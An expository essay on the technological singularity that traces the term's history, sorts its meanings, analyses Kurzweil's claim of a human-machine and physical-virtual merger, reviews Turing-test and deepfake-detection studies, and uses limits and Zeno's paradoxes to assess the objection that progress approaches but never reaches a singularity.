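# The technological singularity as a merger of technology and the world, and the objection that progress approaches a limit it never reaches

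## What "the singularity" means and what the objection says

The technological singularity is a supposed future point, or period, at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that it transforms human life. Writers disagree about what would cause it and what would count as its arrival. For some, it is the moment when machines begin to design better machines without human help. For others, chiefly the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, it is the culmination of a merger between human minds, technology and the physical world. One objection is that technology keeps improving but never reaches the singularity. On this view, progress is like a traveller who covers half the remaining distance each day, getting closer to the destination without ever arriving. This raises the questions of whether there is such a destination and whether progress that only ever gets closer could reach it.

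Three separate questions are easy to confuse: whether the idea of a singularity is coherent, whether it is mathematically possible under a given pattern of growth, and whether there is any evidence for that pattern.

### Where the word comes from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through a long obituary that Stanislaw Ulam wrote for his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The words are Ulam's summary of the conversation, not a quotation from von Neumann, and Ulam gave no date, mechanism or equation for the singularity.

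The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture for IBM. He suggested that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the argument its classic form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Later quotations usually drop that proviso. Good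 thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

Why should the machine be able to improve on itself, and not merely on human work? The philosopher David Chalmers filled in the step. Suppose humans design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design something more intelligent than the best machine humans can design. But it is itself a machine that humans designed, so it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, laid the whole argument out in three premises:

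- human-level AI will exist before long;
- AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after;
- superintelligence will follow soon after that.

Chalmers defined superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise assumes there are no "defeaters", his term for obstacles such as a disaster, a lack of will or a deliberate effort at prevention.

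Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called this a singularity, which Good had not done. The earliest use in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is Vinge's column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, where he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which no observer can see into. (Vinge remembered first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel the year before.) His essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) spread the term. It predicted that technology would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up along with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count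 as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Von Neumann seemed to Vinge to be thinking of ordinary progress carried very far, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some property of regularity fails, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". He did not intend his own use of the term to imply infinity. He took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what comes beyond is harder to know.

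Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide public in the same year with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes the singularity as a period rather than an instant, driven by exponential growth in information technology. The period ends in a world with no distinction between human and machine or between physical and virtual reality. Kurzweil introduces the word with the function 1/x, which exceeds every finite level as x shrinks towards zero, but he does not claim that technology follows such a curve. He writes that growth rates "remain finite, although extraordinarily large", and that the change will look like a rupture only to people whose minds have not kept pace.

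### Nine meanings

Because so many people used the word, it acquired what the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg considered too many meanings. He listed nine in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and noted that writers often combine them; even Vinge's 1993 essay uses several. Five of the nine matter for the objection.

*Accelerating change* is exponential or faster growth in technology, accompanied by economic growth and social change. Sandberg lists Kurzweil as a proponent. This definition alone does not specify an end point. The *intelligence explosion* is Good's feedback loop, in which smarter systems improve themselves and become smarter still. Forethought's recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a loop that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs both of these and better chip production.

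In the sense Sandberg links with Vinge, the singularity is a *prediction horizon*, the point past which people with present knowledge cannot foresee what happens. Technology might cross this point quite smoothly, since it marks only a limit on what forecasters can know. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the strong form of the claim with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. To know where it would move, a person would have to play chess as well as it did.

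The *inflexion point* belongs to a different picture, in which growth follows an S-shaped logistic curve. Sandberg gives the equation for knowledge X with a ceiling K on what anyone can know:

X′(t) = r(K − X)X

Here X′(t) is the speed of growth at time t and r is a constant. Growth is slow at first because X is small, and slow again near the end because K − X is small. With a ceiling of 100, the product (K − X)X is 900 when X is 10, rises to 2,500 when X is 50, and falls back to 900 when X is 90. The singularity, in this sense, is the halfway point, where progress is fastest and begins to slow. Yudkowsky objected that this definition comes with no thesis, since nothing interesting follows from progress being fastest at a particular moment.

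The last version is *infinite progress*, in which the rate of progress in some domain becomes infinite within a finite time. Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought this plausible. The possible exception was the physicist Frank Tipler, whose "Omega Point" theory says that a collapsing universe reaches an infinite state of information at its end. Sandberg also complained that the word "singularity" leads people to assume that every version of the idea has this mathematical form, and so to dismiss them all as unphysical.

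These differences matter to anyone arguing for or against "the singularity" as such. Yudkowsky sorted the field into three schools (accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion) and observed that their milder claims support one another while their strong claims conflict. For example, a forecast that extends the present rate of improvement in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong horizon claim that nobody can forecast beyond that arrival. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim that progress would by then be far faster than the old rate.

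Chalmers divided the senses of the term more coarsely, by strength. In the loose sense, a singularity is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the core sense, it is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence both go to infinity. Chalmers adopted the core sense and accepted that known physics rules out the strict one.

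Whether someone expects a singularity can depend on how they define it. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh expected AI to surpass human intelligence within thirty or forty years, which would already be a singularity under some of Sandberg's definitions. But Walsh used the word only for a machine that redesigns itself and whose intelligence then grows exponentially, and he thought that was improbable.

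### Limits, thresholds and asymptotes

The objection borrows its vocabulary from elementary mathematics, where words such as "approach" and "reach" have exact meanings.

A sequence has a *limit* if, for any distance, however small, all its terms from some point on are within that distance of the limit. In the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on, each term is half as far from 1 as the one before. The tenth term is 1/1,024 short of 1 and later terms are closer, so every term from the tenth on is within 1/1,000 of 1. The same is true of any smaller distance further along the sequence, so the limit is 1, although no term equals 1. A sequence can also reach its limit. The sequence 1/2, 3/4, 1, 1, 1, in which every later term is also 1, has the same limit and reaches it at the third term.

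A *threshold* is a level that counts as arrival and that a sequence can pass after finitely many steps. The halving sequence passes a threshold of 0.9 at its fourth term, 0.9375, and a threshold of 0.99 at its seventh.

An *asymptote* is a straight line that a curve on a graph approaches. On a graph with time along the bottom, a horizontal asymptote is a level that the quantity keeps approaching as time goes on, as Sandberg's X approaches K. A vertical asymptote is a date. The quantity passes every finite level before that date, and the formula gives no value on the date itself. *Exponential growth*, which means growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, also passes every finite level eventually, but the quantity is finite at every moment.

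Three quantities that all start at 1 show the contrast:

| Time t | Horizontal asymptote at 2: 2 − 1/(1 + t) | Exponential: 2^t | Vertical asymptote at t = 1: 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.47 | 1.87 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 | 1.99 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2 | no value |
| 10 | 1.91 | 1,024 | the growth process has no such date |

Walsh uses the last two formulas to make a point he modestly calls a quibble: many advocates of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, and an exponential curve has no mathematical singularity.

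Exponential growth may still produce a shock while the quantity remains finite. Kurzweil tells of a man who owns a lake where the lily pads double every few days. They cover less than 1 percent of the water when he goes on holiday. Seven doublings later, a 128-fold increase, they cover all of it and his fish are dead.

All of these notions assume a quantity that can be plotted. Walsh and Chalmers both assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligence can be measured and compared across systems, and Walsh points out that the shape of the curve then depends on the scale. The exponential quantity in the table becomes a straight line when measured by its number of doublings, because that number goes up by one for each unit of time.

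### The convergence objection

The objection is that each advance in technology brings the singularity nearer but closes only part of the remaining distance, so the distance keeps shrinking without reaching zero and the singularity never arrives. Walsh makes the closest published argument, which is about machines that improve themselves. If each generation improves by half as much as the one before, the improvements can continue forever, but the system's intelligence will never exceed twice its starting value.

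The strength of the objection depends on which kind of singularity is meant. Infinite progress would need a vertical asymptote. Chalmers's superintelligence is a threshold, though a high one. A prediction horizon describes how far ahead forecasters can predict, and it is not obvious what distance anyone would be halving on the way to it. Kurzweil's "no distinction between human and machine" might describe either a limit or a threshold, depending on what has to merge and how completely.

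## What would merge with what

Kurzweil claims that after the singularity "no distinction" will remain between people and machines, or between physical surroundings and virtual ones. The background to this claim is *The Six Epochs*, where he divides the history of the universe into epochs that each use the information-processing methods of the one before. The first four are physics and chemistry, life and DNA, brains, and technology. In the fifth, which he says begins with the singularity, human technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads out from Earth and "saturates" the matter and energy it meets.

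In the 2005 version, human and machine merge inside the brain. Nanobots, robots a few thousandths of a millimetre across, would travel through its capillaries and exchange signals with neurons. Kurzweil expects the machine part of a person's intelligence to at least double in power every year while the biological part stays the same. At that rate, a machine part that started at 1 percent of the total would overtake the biological part within seven years.

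Physical and virtual reality would merge in two ways. The nanobots in the brain can also produce virtual reality. Kurzweil's 2001 piece *The Singularity* describes how they block the signals from a person's senses and substitute the signals that a virtual environment would produce, which would make virtual surroundings as convincing as physical ones. Another kind of nanobot, the "foglet", links up with others outside the body to form any structure on demand, so physical surroundings would become as easy to change as virtual ones.

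Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, puts much of the new hardware outside the head. Brain–computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between neurons and machines, would connect the upper layers of the neocortex to simulated neurons in the cloud. He expects this in the 2030s, and expects people to have extended their minds many millions of times over by 2045. He now calls the matter of epoch six "computronium", meaning matter that computes as densely as possible. According to Kurzweil, humanity is still in the technological epoch and will enter epoch five when a computer passes the Turing test by conversing in text so well that people cannot tell it from a human. He has predicted since 1999 that this will happen by 2029.

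### Why the claim needs interpreting

A merger normally turns two separate things into one, but technology was never separate from the world. A computer is a physical object, and the virtual room it displays depends on electrical charges in its chips. Saying that technology will merge with the world is like saying that Paris will merge with France. "Human" and "machine" are a better pair, since people can exist without machines. But Kurzweil calls today's civilization human-machine already, so the merger he predicts must involve more than people using tools.

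Kurzweil's phrase "no distinction" is also too strong for his own scenario. In the 2005 book, some people decline enhancement and see superhuman machines as devoted servants. These people still differ from the machines. In the 2001 piece, a person with nanobots in the brain can leave them idle and stay in what Kurzweil calls "real reality", or switch them on and enter a virtual one, so the two remain distinct.

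The claim therefore needs a more exact reading. There are at least four, and they are true under different conditions:

- *Functional integration*: a person and a tool have merged if the tool does part of the person's perceiving, remembering or thinking, and does it so dependably that an explanation of how the person does these things would have to include it.
- *Indistinguishability*: two things have merged, for a particular observer using a particular test, if the observer's verdicts about which is which are no more informative than coin tosses.
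- *Identity*: two things have merged if they are one and the same, so that whatever is true of one is true of the other. For whole categories, this would mean that every human is a machine and every machine is human.
- *Saturation*: a region has merged with technology if nearly all its matter and energy is doing computation, about as efficiently as physics allows.

Kurzweil's writing supports all four. Nanobots and cloud neurons are a form of integration, and the Turing test is a test of indistinguishability. His remark that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological" suggests identity, at least in one direction. Saturation is his own term, and he requires only that intelligence come close to the physical limit, so a few unconverted atoms would not matter. In a dialogue at the end of the 2005 chapter, a woman worries that her biological body will waste precious matter,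 and Kurzweil's character reassures her that the entire biosphere is less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system.

Switching between readings of "merger" can make the claim look better supported than it is. A chatbot that passes the Turing test is indistinguishable from a person in conversation, but it need not be connected to anyone's brain. Yet Kurzweil treats passing the test as the start of an epoch that he defines by integration.

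### Four hard cases

Four cases show how much the readings differ. The first is the cochlear implant, which stimulates a deaf person's auditory nerve and which Kurzweil cited in 2001 as an early step towards merger. The second is a virtual room in which nobody can find a flaw. The third is a replica of a human being that passes every available test. The fourth is a notebook, from a philosophical argument that needs some explanation.

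*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that the mind doesn't stop at the skin and skull, because the environment can play an active part in thinking. The philosopher Brie Gertler divides the argument into two parts. The first is about processing. A calculator that a woman always keeps clipped to her and uses consistently may be part of her cognitive system. The second, more contentious part is about beliefs. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook, which he consults whenever he needs it. Suppose he looks up the address of a museum he wants to visit. We would say that a person with a healthy memory believed the museum was there even before she recalled the address. Otto's notebook does for him what memory does for her. If beliefs depend on the role that information plays and not on where it is stored, Otto also believed the museum was there before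 he looked, and his belief was partly in the notebook.

Critics reply that if nobody would call a look-up on paper remembering, perhaps a similar process in a head should not count as remembering either. Choosing between these two principles seems to require first deciding whether minds can extend beyond the body, which is the point in dispute. The Otto example concerns a standing belief, the kind people have while thinking about something else. Clark and Chalmers were sceptical about extending consciousness in the same way, so their case does not support Kurzweil's further prediction that merging with AI will expand consciousness.

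| Case | Functional integration | Indistinguishability | Identity | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | Yes, with its wearer | No, a scan reveals it | No | No |
| Otto's notebook | Yes, if Clark and Chalmers are right | No | No | No, paper does not compute |
| Flawless virtual room | Not required | Yes, to someone inside | No | Only in the computer that runs it |
| Replica that passes every test | No, it has no link to anyone's mind | Yes, with present tests | Not with the original | At most in the replica itself |

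None of these cases is a merger in the sense of identity. If Clark and Chalmers are right, integration is about as old as writing, so its existence alone cannot be a singularity. The amount of integration would be new. Kurzweil claims that the machine part will come to do most of a person's thinking, a higher standard that Otto's notebook does not meet.

### Indistinguishable is not identical

If a replica and the person it copies are in the same room, one can leave while the other stays, so there are two of them, however alike they are. They might still belong to the same kind, both human or both conscious. But passing every existing test wouldn't settle that, because a future test might reveal a difference, and some differences might be impossible to test for. Kurzweil himself holds that no scientific test could settle whether a convincing machine is conscious, because any consciousness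 detector would have to rely on philosophical assumptions.

Indistinguishability follows different rules from identity. If a scale detects only differences of 2 grams or more, it can't distinguish a 100-gram weight from a 101-gram weight, or the 101-gram weight from a 102-gram weight, but it can distinguish the first from the third. With identity, if A is B and B is C, then A must be C. Indistinguishability also depends on the instrument, since a more sensitive scale can distinguish all three weights without any change in the weights themselves.

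Two things can be clearly different even when no sharp boundary separates them. If surgeons replaced a person's neurons with chips, one at a time, nobody could say which operation turned the human into a machine. Likewise, day becomes night at no exact second, although noon and midnight are clearly different. The lack of a sharp starting point therefore does not make the merger claim incoherent, as a critic might argue, or show that the difference between human and machine has disappeared, as a supporter might.

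### Are virtual things real?

Chalmers's argument that virtual reality is genuine reality supports Kurzweil's claim about physical and virtual reality. *The Virtual and the Real* (Chalmers, 2018) defends "virtual digitalism", the view that virtual objects are digital objects. In a Futures Podcast interview, *Virtual Reality is Genuine Reality w/ David Chalmers*, he explains that they consist of computational processes running on a computer. These processes really exist, and they affect each other and what the user experiences. So a virtual tree exists, although it is a different sort of thing from an oak. Many people instead regard a virtual world as an illusion or a fiction, in which a virtual tree is no more real than a tree in a novel.

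In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers takes the argument further. He says that nobody can rule out that our world is a computer simulation. If it is a perfect and permanent one, every flower anyone has ever seen was digital. It makes more sense to say that those flowers are real and digital than to say that there are no flowers, in which case being digital does not prevent a thing from being real.

Champagne (2024), in *The Virtual isn’t Real*, replied with five differences that would remain even if nobody could currently tell a virtual world from the real one:

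- Programmers make the regularities of a virtual world, whereas people discover those of the real one.
- Any virtual world is younger than the reality in which somebody built it.
- It will also end sooner, because every machine eventually fails.
- It cannot support a living body. A virtual dinner may look and feel right, but it does not feed anyone.
- It is an artefact. A holographic tiger is a kind of hologram and not a kind of tiger.

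Champagne argues that what people call indistinguishable is only indistinguishable "for you now", and he compares the question with authenticating paintings. An expert who cannot spot a forgery by looking harder can trace who has owned the painting, and it is still a forgery even if everybody forgets where it came from.

Champagne argues that when one video-game character punches another, the fist does not cause the injury, because the computer produces both images. Chalmers can answer this because he identifies the fist with a data structure, not the picture, and a change in one data structure can physically cause a change in another. Champagne also objects that Chalmers merely assumes that we have always lived in a simulation, but Chalmers needs this only as a hypothesis to show that things could be both digital and real. The points about history and bodies are harder to answer for the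 headsets and implants that people might build, because users would come to the virtual world from an older one where they still have to eat.

Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, made a narrower objection. Chalmers counts a virtual calculator as a real calculator because it really calculates. Juul answered that virtual reality always implements only selected features of what it models. A virtual calculator can still be a real one because a calculator only has to calculate, but a virtual car lacks a real car's ability to take passengers somewhere.

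The dispute matters less to the merger claim than it might appear, because Kurzweil's claim requires more than Chalmers's view supports. Even if Chalmers is right that virtual tables are real, they are still digital, and wooden tables, as far as anyone knows, are not. Both can be real without being the same kind of thing, just as whales and sharks are both real animals. Virtual realism removes the contrast between "virtual" and "real" but leaves the contrast between "virtual" and "physical". If our own world is a simulation, the second contrast weakens, since wooden tables are digital too. But they would have been digital before anyone invented computers, so no future technology would have brought about the merger.

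### What people can and cannot tell apart

Experiments can measure indistinguishability. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges chat by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. The researchers recruited 126 students and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 percent of its games when it was told to play an introverted young person who uses slang. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions, was chosen in 56 percent, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 percent. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa fell to 36 and 38 percent.

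GPT-4.5 easily passed by the usual standard, but at 73 percent it was not strictly indistinguishable from a human, because judges who could detect no difference would choose the machine half the time. These judges responded to some difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it, so reversing all their verdicts would have given the right answer 73 percent of the time. LLaMa's 56 percent looks closer to chance, but it combines 45 percent among the students with 65 percent among the online workers.

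When Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and longer, fifteen-minute conversations, the judges were still often fooled. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they took GPT-5 for the human 59 percent of the time, LLaMa 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent.

An earlier trial had the opposite result. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) tested GPT-4 without a time limit, and only one participant mistook it for a person. A newer model has since passed without a time limit. In May 2026, *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen expected the model to fail, partly because its training data probably contained much less Finnish than English and partly because everyday Finnish differs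 so much from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and 3 could not decide. That is close to chance, though with so few judges, the result is also consistent with a true ability to be right nearly twice as often as wrong.

In 23 rounds, judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. They were right in 2 of those rounds and wrong in 15, because the model had usually written the colloquial text. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the outcome depends on what judges believe about AI as well as on what the model can do. It also depends on the community. In a trial they cite among rock climbers, a model got the facts and the slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

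Studies of faces and voices show the same dependence on the observer, the material and the question:

- *Faces from ChatGPT.* *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025) reports that participants recognised 62 percent of real photographs as real but only 20 percent of synthetic faces as synthetic. They took the fakes for real more often than they did the photographs.
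- *Faces and voices from other generators.* In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), participants still favoured the real ones. They classified 36.8 percent of real faces as real, against 21.3 percent of synthetic faces. The gap for voices was smaller, at 28.2 against 24.3 percent.
- *Cloned voices.* Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners thought a clone and its original were the same person about 80 percent of the time. When the question was whether a voice came from AI, they recognised the AI voices about 60 percent of the time.

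*What you see is not what you get anymore* (2025) describes an experiment in which people sorted real and AI-generated faces with 48 percent accuracy, which rose to 59 percent after training on typical flaws in AI-generated images. The faces had not changed, so any "merger" of real and synthetic faces in this experiment depended on the viewer.

These results all concern indistinguishability, mostly in one medium at a time. A text conversation, for example, does not test whether a machine could pass as human in person. None of the results measures whether people and machines have become parts of one system.

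For that, brain implants are more relevant, and one obvious measurement is how fast they carry information. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) gives two early figures. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain–machine interface, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts extrapolated this to the speed of speech by 2020. Two measurements are very little evidence for a forecast. Adding 38 bits every four years would have given 173 bits a minute by 2020, while multiplying by 20 would have given more than a million. The figures are also two decades old and don't show what present devices can do.

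Nordmann's main objection was that sending those bits took intense concentration, and that a real link between mind and machine would require far more knowledge of how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain. This fits the definition of integration, which concerns what a device does for its user rather than how fast it is. Otto's notebook is slow, yet he relies on it as other people rely on memory. A fast connection that took great effort to operate would be more like a keyboard. Kurzweil seems to recognise this, since he envisages machine intelligence at billions of places in the brain, not just "one thin pipe" to an outside computer.

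### Merger without acceleration, and acceleration without merger

Kurzweil presents merger and accelerating progress as parts of one event, but either could happen without the other. Suppose technology improves at a steady or even falling rate for the next three centuries, and nearly everyone ends up with an implant that does most of their remembering and calculating. Humans and machines would have merged, in the sense of functional integration, even though progress never sped up. Now suppose AI systems in data centres design better successors at an ever faster rate, while people still think with unaided brains. That would be the kind of intelligence explosion Good described, without a merger of humans and machines.

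The other readings don't depend on acceleration either. Engineers could make virtual rooms flawless by removing one defect a year. A civilization that turned the same mass of rock into computers every year would eventually fill a planet with them without speeding up. Conversely, software could improve at an accelerating rate on a fixed stock of computers without changing the share of matter that does computation. Faster progress also cannot produce identity between two distinct things, since improving a replica does not turn it into the original.

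Kurzweil offers reasons to expect merger and acceleration together. He argues that smaller, cheaper computers would make implants practical, and that nonbiological intelligence will allow the acceleration to continue when change becomes too fast for biological brains to follow. These causal predictions need their own evidence. Without it, a successful brain implant does not show that progress is speeding up, and a merger remains possible even if progress must slow down.

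## Halving the remaining distance

Written out in full, the convergence objection has four premises:

1. Each advance in technology closes only a fraction of the remaining gap to the singularity.
2. A gap that shrinks by a fraction at a time is never zero after finitely many steps.
3. The singularity requires a gap of zero.
4. Each step takes at least some fixed amount of time, such as a year.

It follows that technology never reaches the singularity. The first three premises only show that no finite number of steps is enough. Premise 4 rules out fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. People who compare progress to endless halving usually leave this premise unstated. If they describe a traveller who covers half the remaining distance each day, the words "each day" imply it.

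### How quickly the gap shrinks

Half of a positive number is still positive, so a gap that keeps halving never disappears. But less than 1 percent of the original gap remains after seven halvings, and less than 0.1 percent after ten.

More generally, if each step closes a fraction f of the gap, the share that remains after n steps is (1 − f)^n. To bring the gap down to a share s of its original size takes the smallest whole number of steps n for which

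n ≥ log(1/s) / log(1/(1 − f))

For halving, f is 1/2. If s is 0.01, the formula gives log 100 / log 2, or about 6.6, so seven steps are enough. Even when each step closes only a tenth of the gap, the number of steps is modest:

| Share of the gap closed at each step | Steps until at most 1% remains | Until at most 0.1% remains | Until at most a millionth remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 66 | 132 |
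| 50% | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| 90% | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The formula assumes that every step closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, which Premise 1 doesn't guarantee. Suppose the first step closes 1/4 of the gap, the next closes 1/9 of what is left, the next 1/16, and so on. After the first three steps, the gap is 75 percent, about 67 percent, and 62.5 percent of its original size. It shrinks at every step but never falls below 50 percent. So progress that always gets closer to its destination may come as close as anyone likes, but it may also never get past the halfway point.

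### Zeno's runner arrives

The objection resembles the dichotomy, a paradox by the Greek philosopher Zeno of Elea (born around 490 BC). Zeno's mentor Parmenides held that all change is an illusion, and Zeno defended him by arguing that the ordinary belief in motion leads to absurdity. Zeno's book is lost, so we know the argument only from reports, chiefly Aristotle's. According to Aristotle, Zeno argued that nothing moves because a moving thing must reach the halfway point before it reaches its goal.

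The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno's Paradoxes* illustrates this with the mythical runner Atalanta, who is trying to catch a bus. She has to run half the distance to the stop, then half of what remains, and so on. Her run therefore has infinitely many parts, and it seems she can never finish it.

In *Zeno's Paradoxes of Motion*, Norton gives two reasons why someone might think so. One is the belief that infinitely many distances, all greater than zero, must add up to an infinite distance. This is true of 1 + 1 + 1 + … but not of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, whose running totals (1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on) have the limit 1.

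In the nineteenth century, the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy turned this observation into a definition: the sum of an infinite series is the limit of its running totals, if they have one. Some series have no such limit. For example, 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … seems to equal 0 if you group it as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + …, but 1 if you group it as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + …. Its running totals alternate between 1 and 0, so by Cauchy's definition it has no sum.

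The other reason, which Norton considers closer to Zeno's point, is that nobody can complete an infinite list of tasks, because it has no last task. Norton replies that completing a list means doing everything on it, and that only a finite list has to have a last item. If Atalanta runs at a constant speed and takes one minute, she passes the halfway point after half a minute, the three-quarter point after three-quarters of a minute, and so on. She passes every point on Zeno's list before the minute is up. The list includes only places before the bus stop, and she reaches the stop itself when the minute ends.

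This answer works because the time for each part of the run shrinks along with the distance. Aristotle had already pointed out in *Physics* that half the distance takes half the time. He argued that nobody can cover an infinitely long road in a finite time, but that a finite road with infinitely many parts is different, because the time has infinitely many parts too. He later found this answer incomplete and added that the halves of a continuous run exist only "potentially" unless the runner does something to separate them, such as stopping. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno’s Paradoxes*, this treatment was generally accepted until the late nineteenth century. In today's standard solution, the path actually has infinitely many parts, and the runner can cross them all.

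Aristotle's stops illustrate what premise 4 adds. If Atalanta rests for one second at every point on Zeno's list, she never arrives, because infinitely many one-second rests take forever. If instead her first rest lasts half a minute, her second a quarter of a minute, and so on, the rests add up to one minute. With one minute of running, she reaches the bus stop in two minutes. Both runs have the same infinite list of stages, but only the first has a minimum time for each stage.

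An ancient Chinese paradox has the minimum time built in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miscellaneous Paradoxes* translates it as a claim about a one-foot stick: if you take away half of it every day, it will not run out in "a myriad ages". This is true if the stick is endlessly divisible, since only finitely many days have passed on any date. (A real stick would be about as short as an atom after 32 days. Premise 2 assumes a gap that can keep halving, and some gaps can't. If a virtual room has 1,000 flaws and engineers fix at least half of those remaining each year, they will have fixed the last one by the tenth year, because there is no such thing as half a flaw.)

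Like the stick, the distance left to the traveller in the objection halves each day. With 64 kilometres to go, he walks 32 on the first day, 16 on the second and only 62.5 metres on the tenth. He never arrives because he keeps slowing down, not because the road has infinitely many parts. At a steady 32 kilometres a day, he would arrive at the end of the second day. So Zeno's paradox does not support the objection on its own. The objector has to show that progress slows down as the traveller does.

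Premise 4 is slightly stronger than it needs to be. Suppose successive steps take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. They have no minimum length, but together they still take forever, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, known as the harmonic series, eventually passes every finite total. It grows very slowly, taking 12,367 steps to pass ten years. The objection requires only that the step times add up to infinity, and a fixed minimum is the simplest way to ensure that.

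### What counts as arriving

Suppose a technology has a score with an upper limit of 100, and every five years engineers close half of the remaining gap. Starting from 0, the score goes to 50, 75, 87.5, 93.75 and 96.9. It will eventually pass any threshold below 100, but it will never reach 100 itself.

If the destination is exactly 100, the objection is correct. After a century, the gap has halved twenty times and is less than a millionth of its original size, but it never reaches zero. A merger of humans and machines that allowed no difference between them would be this kind of destination, provided the differences could keep shrinking by fractions.

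If the destination is a threshold below 100, the objection fails. The score passes 95 at the fifth step, after 25 years, and 99 at the seventh, after 35. It passes any threshold below 100 in a finite number of steps, and therefore in a finite time, even if the steps get longer. If the first step took five years and each later one took twice as long as the one before, the score would still pass 99, but only after 635 years.

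Chalmers's superintelligence, Good's ultraintelligent machine and Kurzweil's saturated universe are all thresholds. Even indistinguishability is a threshold for an observer of limited sensitivity. Someone who can't notice a difference of less than 1 percent of the original gap will notice none after seven halvings.

A defender of the objection can reply that the limit might be lower than the threshold. If machine intelligence can only approach 100 and superintelligence begins at 150, no number of steps will be enough. Walsh's self-improving system, which never exceeds twice its starting intelligence, would also fall short if the threshold were more than double the starting level. This reply is better than the original objection, but it depends on where the limit and the threshold are, not on the system never quite reaching its limit.

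The threshold might also move. Béchard, in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, writes that people constantly move the targets for artificial general intelligence. Zeno also had a paradox about a moving target, in which Achilles chases a tortoise and must always first reach the place where it was. In Norton's version, Achilles runs at speed 1 and the tortoise, which starts half a unit ahead, moves at speed 1/2. Each time Achilles reaches the tortoise's previous position, the gap has halved, and he catches it at time 1. So a pursuer can still catch a receding target if it moves more slowly than he does. If people instead raise the standard every time a machine meets it, no machine will ever qualify, but that is because of how they define intelligence.

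Finally, there may be no endpoint. A quantity that keeps doubling, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on, has no final value, so there is no gap to close by a fraction at each step. If 1,000 were chosen as the endpoint, the gap would shrink from 999 to 998, 996 and 992, by more each time, and the quantity would pass 1,000 at the tenth doubling. Infinity would not work as an endpoint either, because every finite quantity is infinitely far from it and half of an infinite gap is still infinite. The objection therefore does not apply to open-ended growth, which includes the accelerating change in Sandberg's list.

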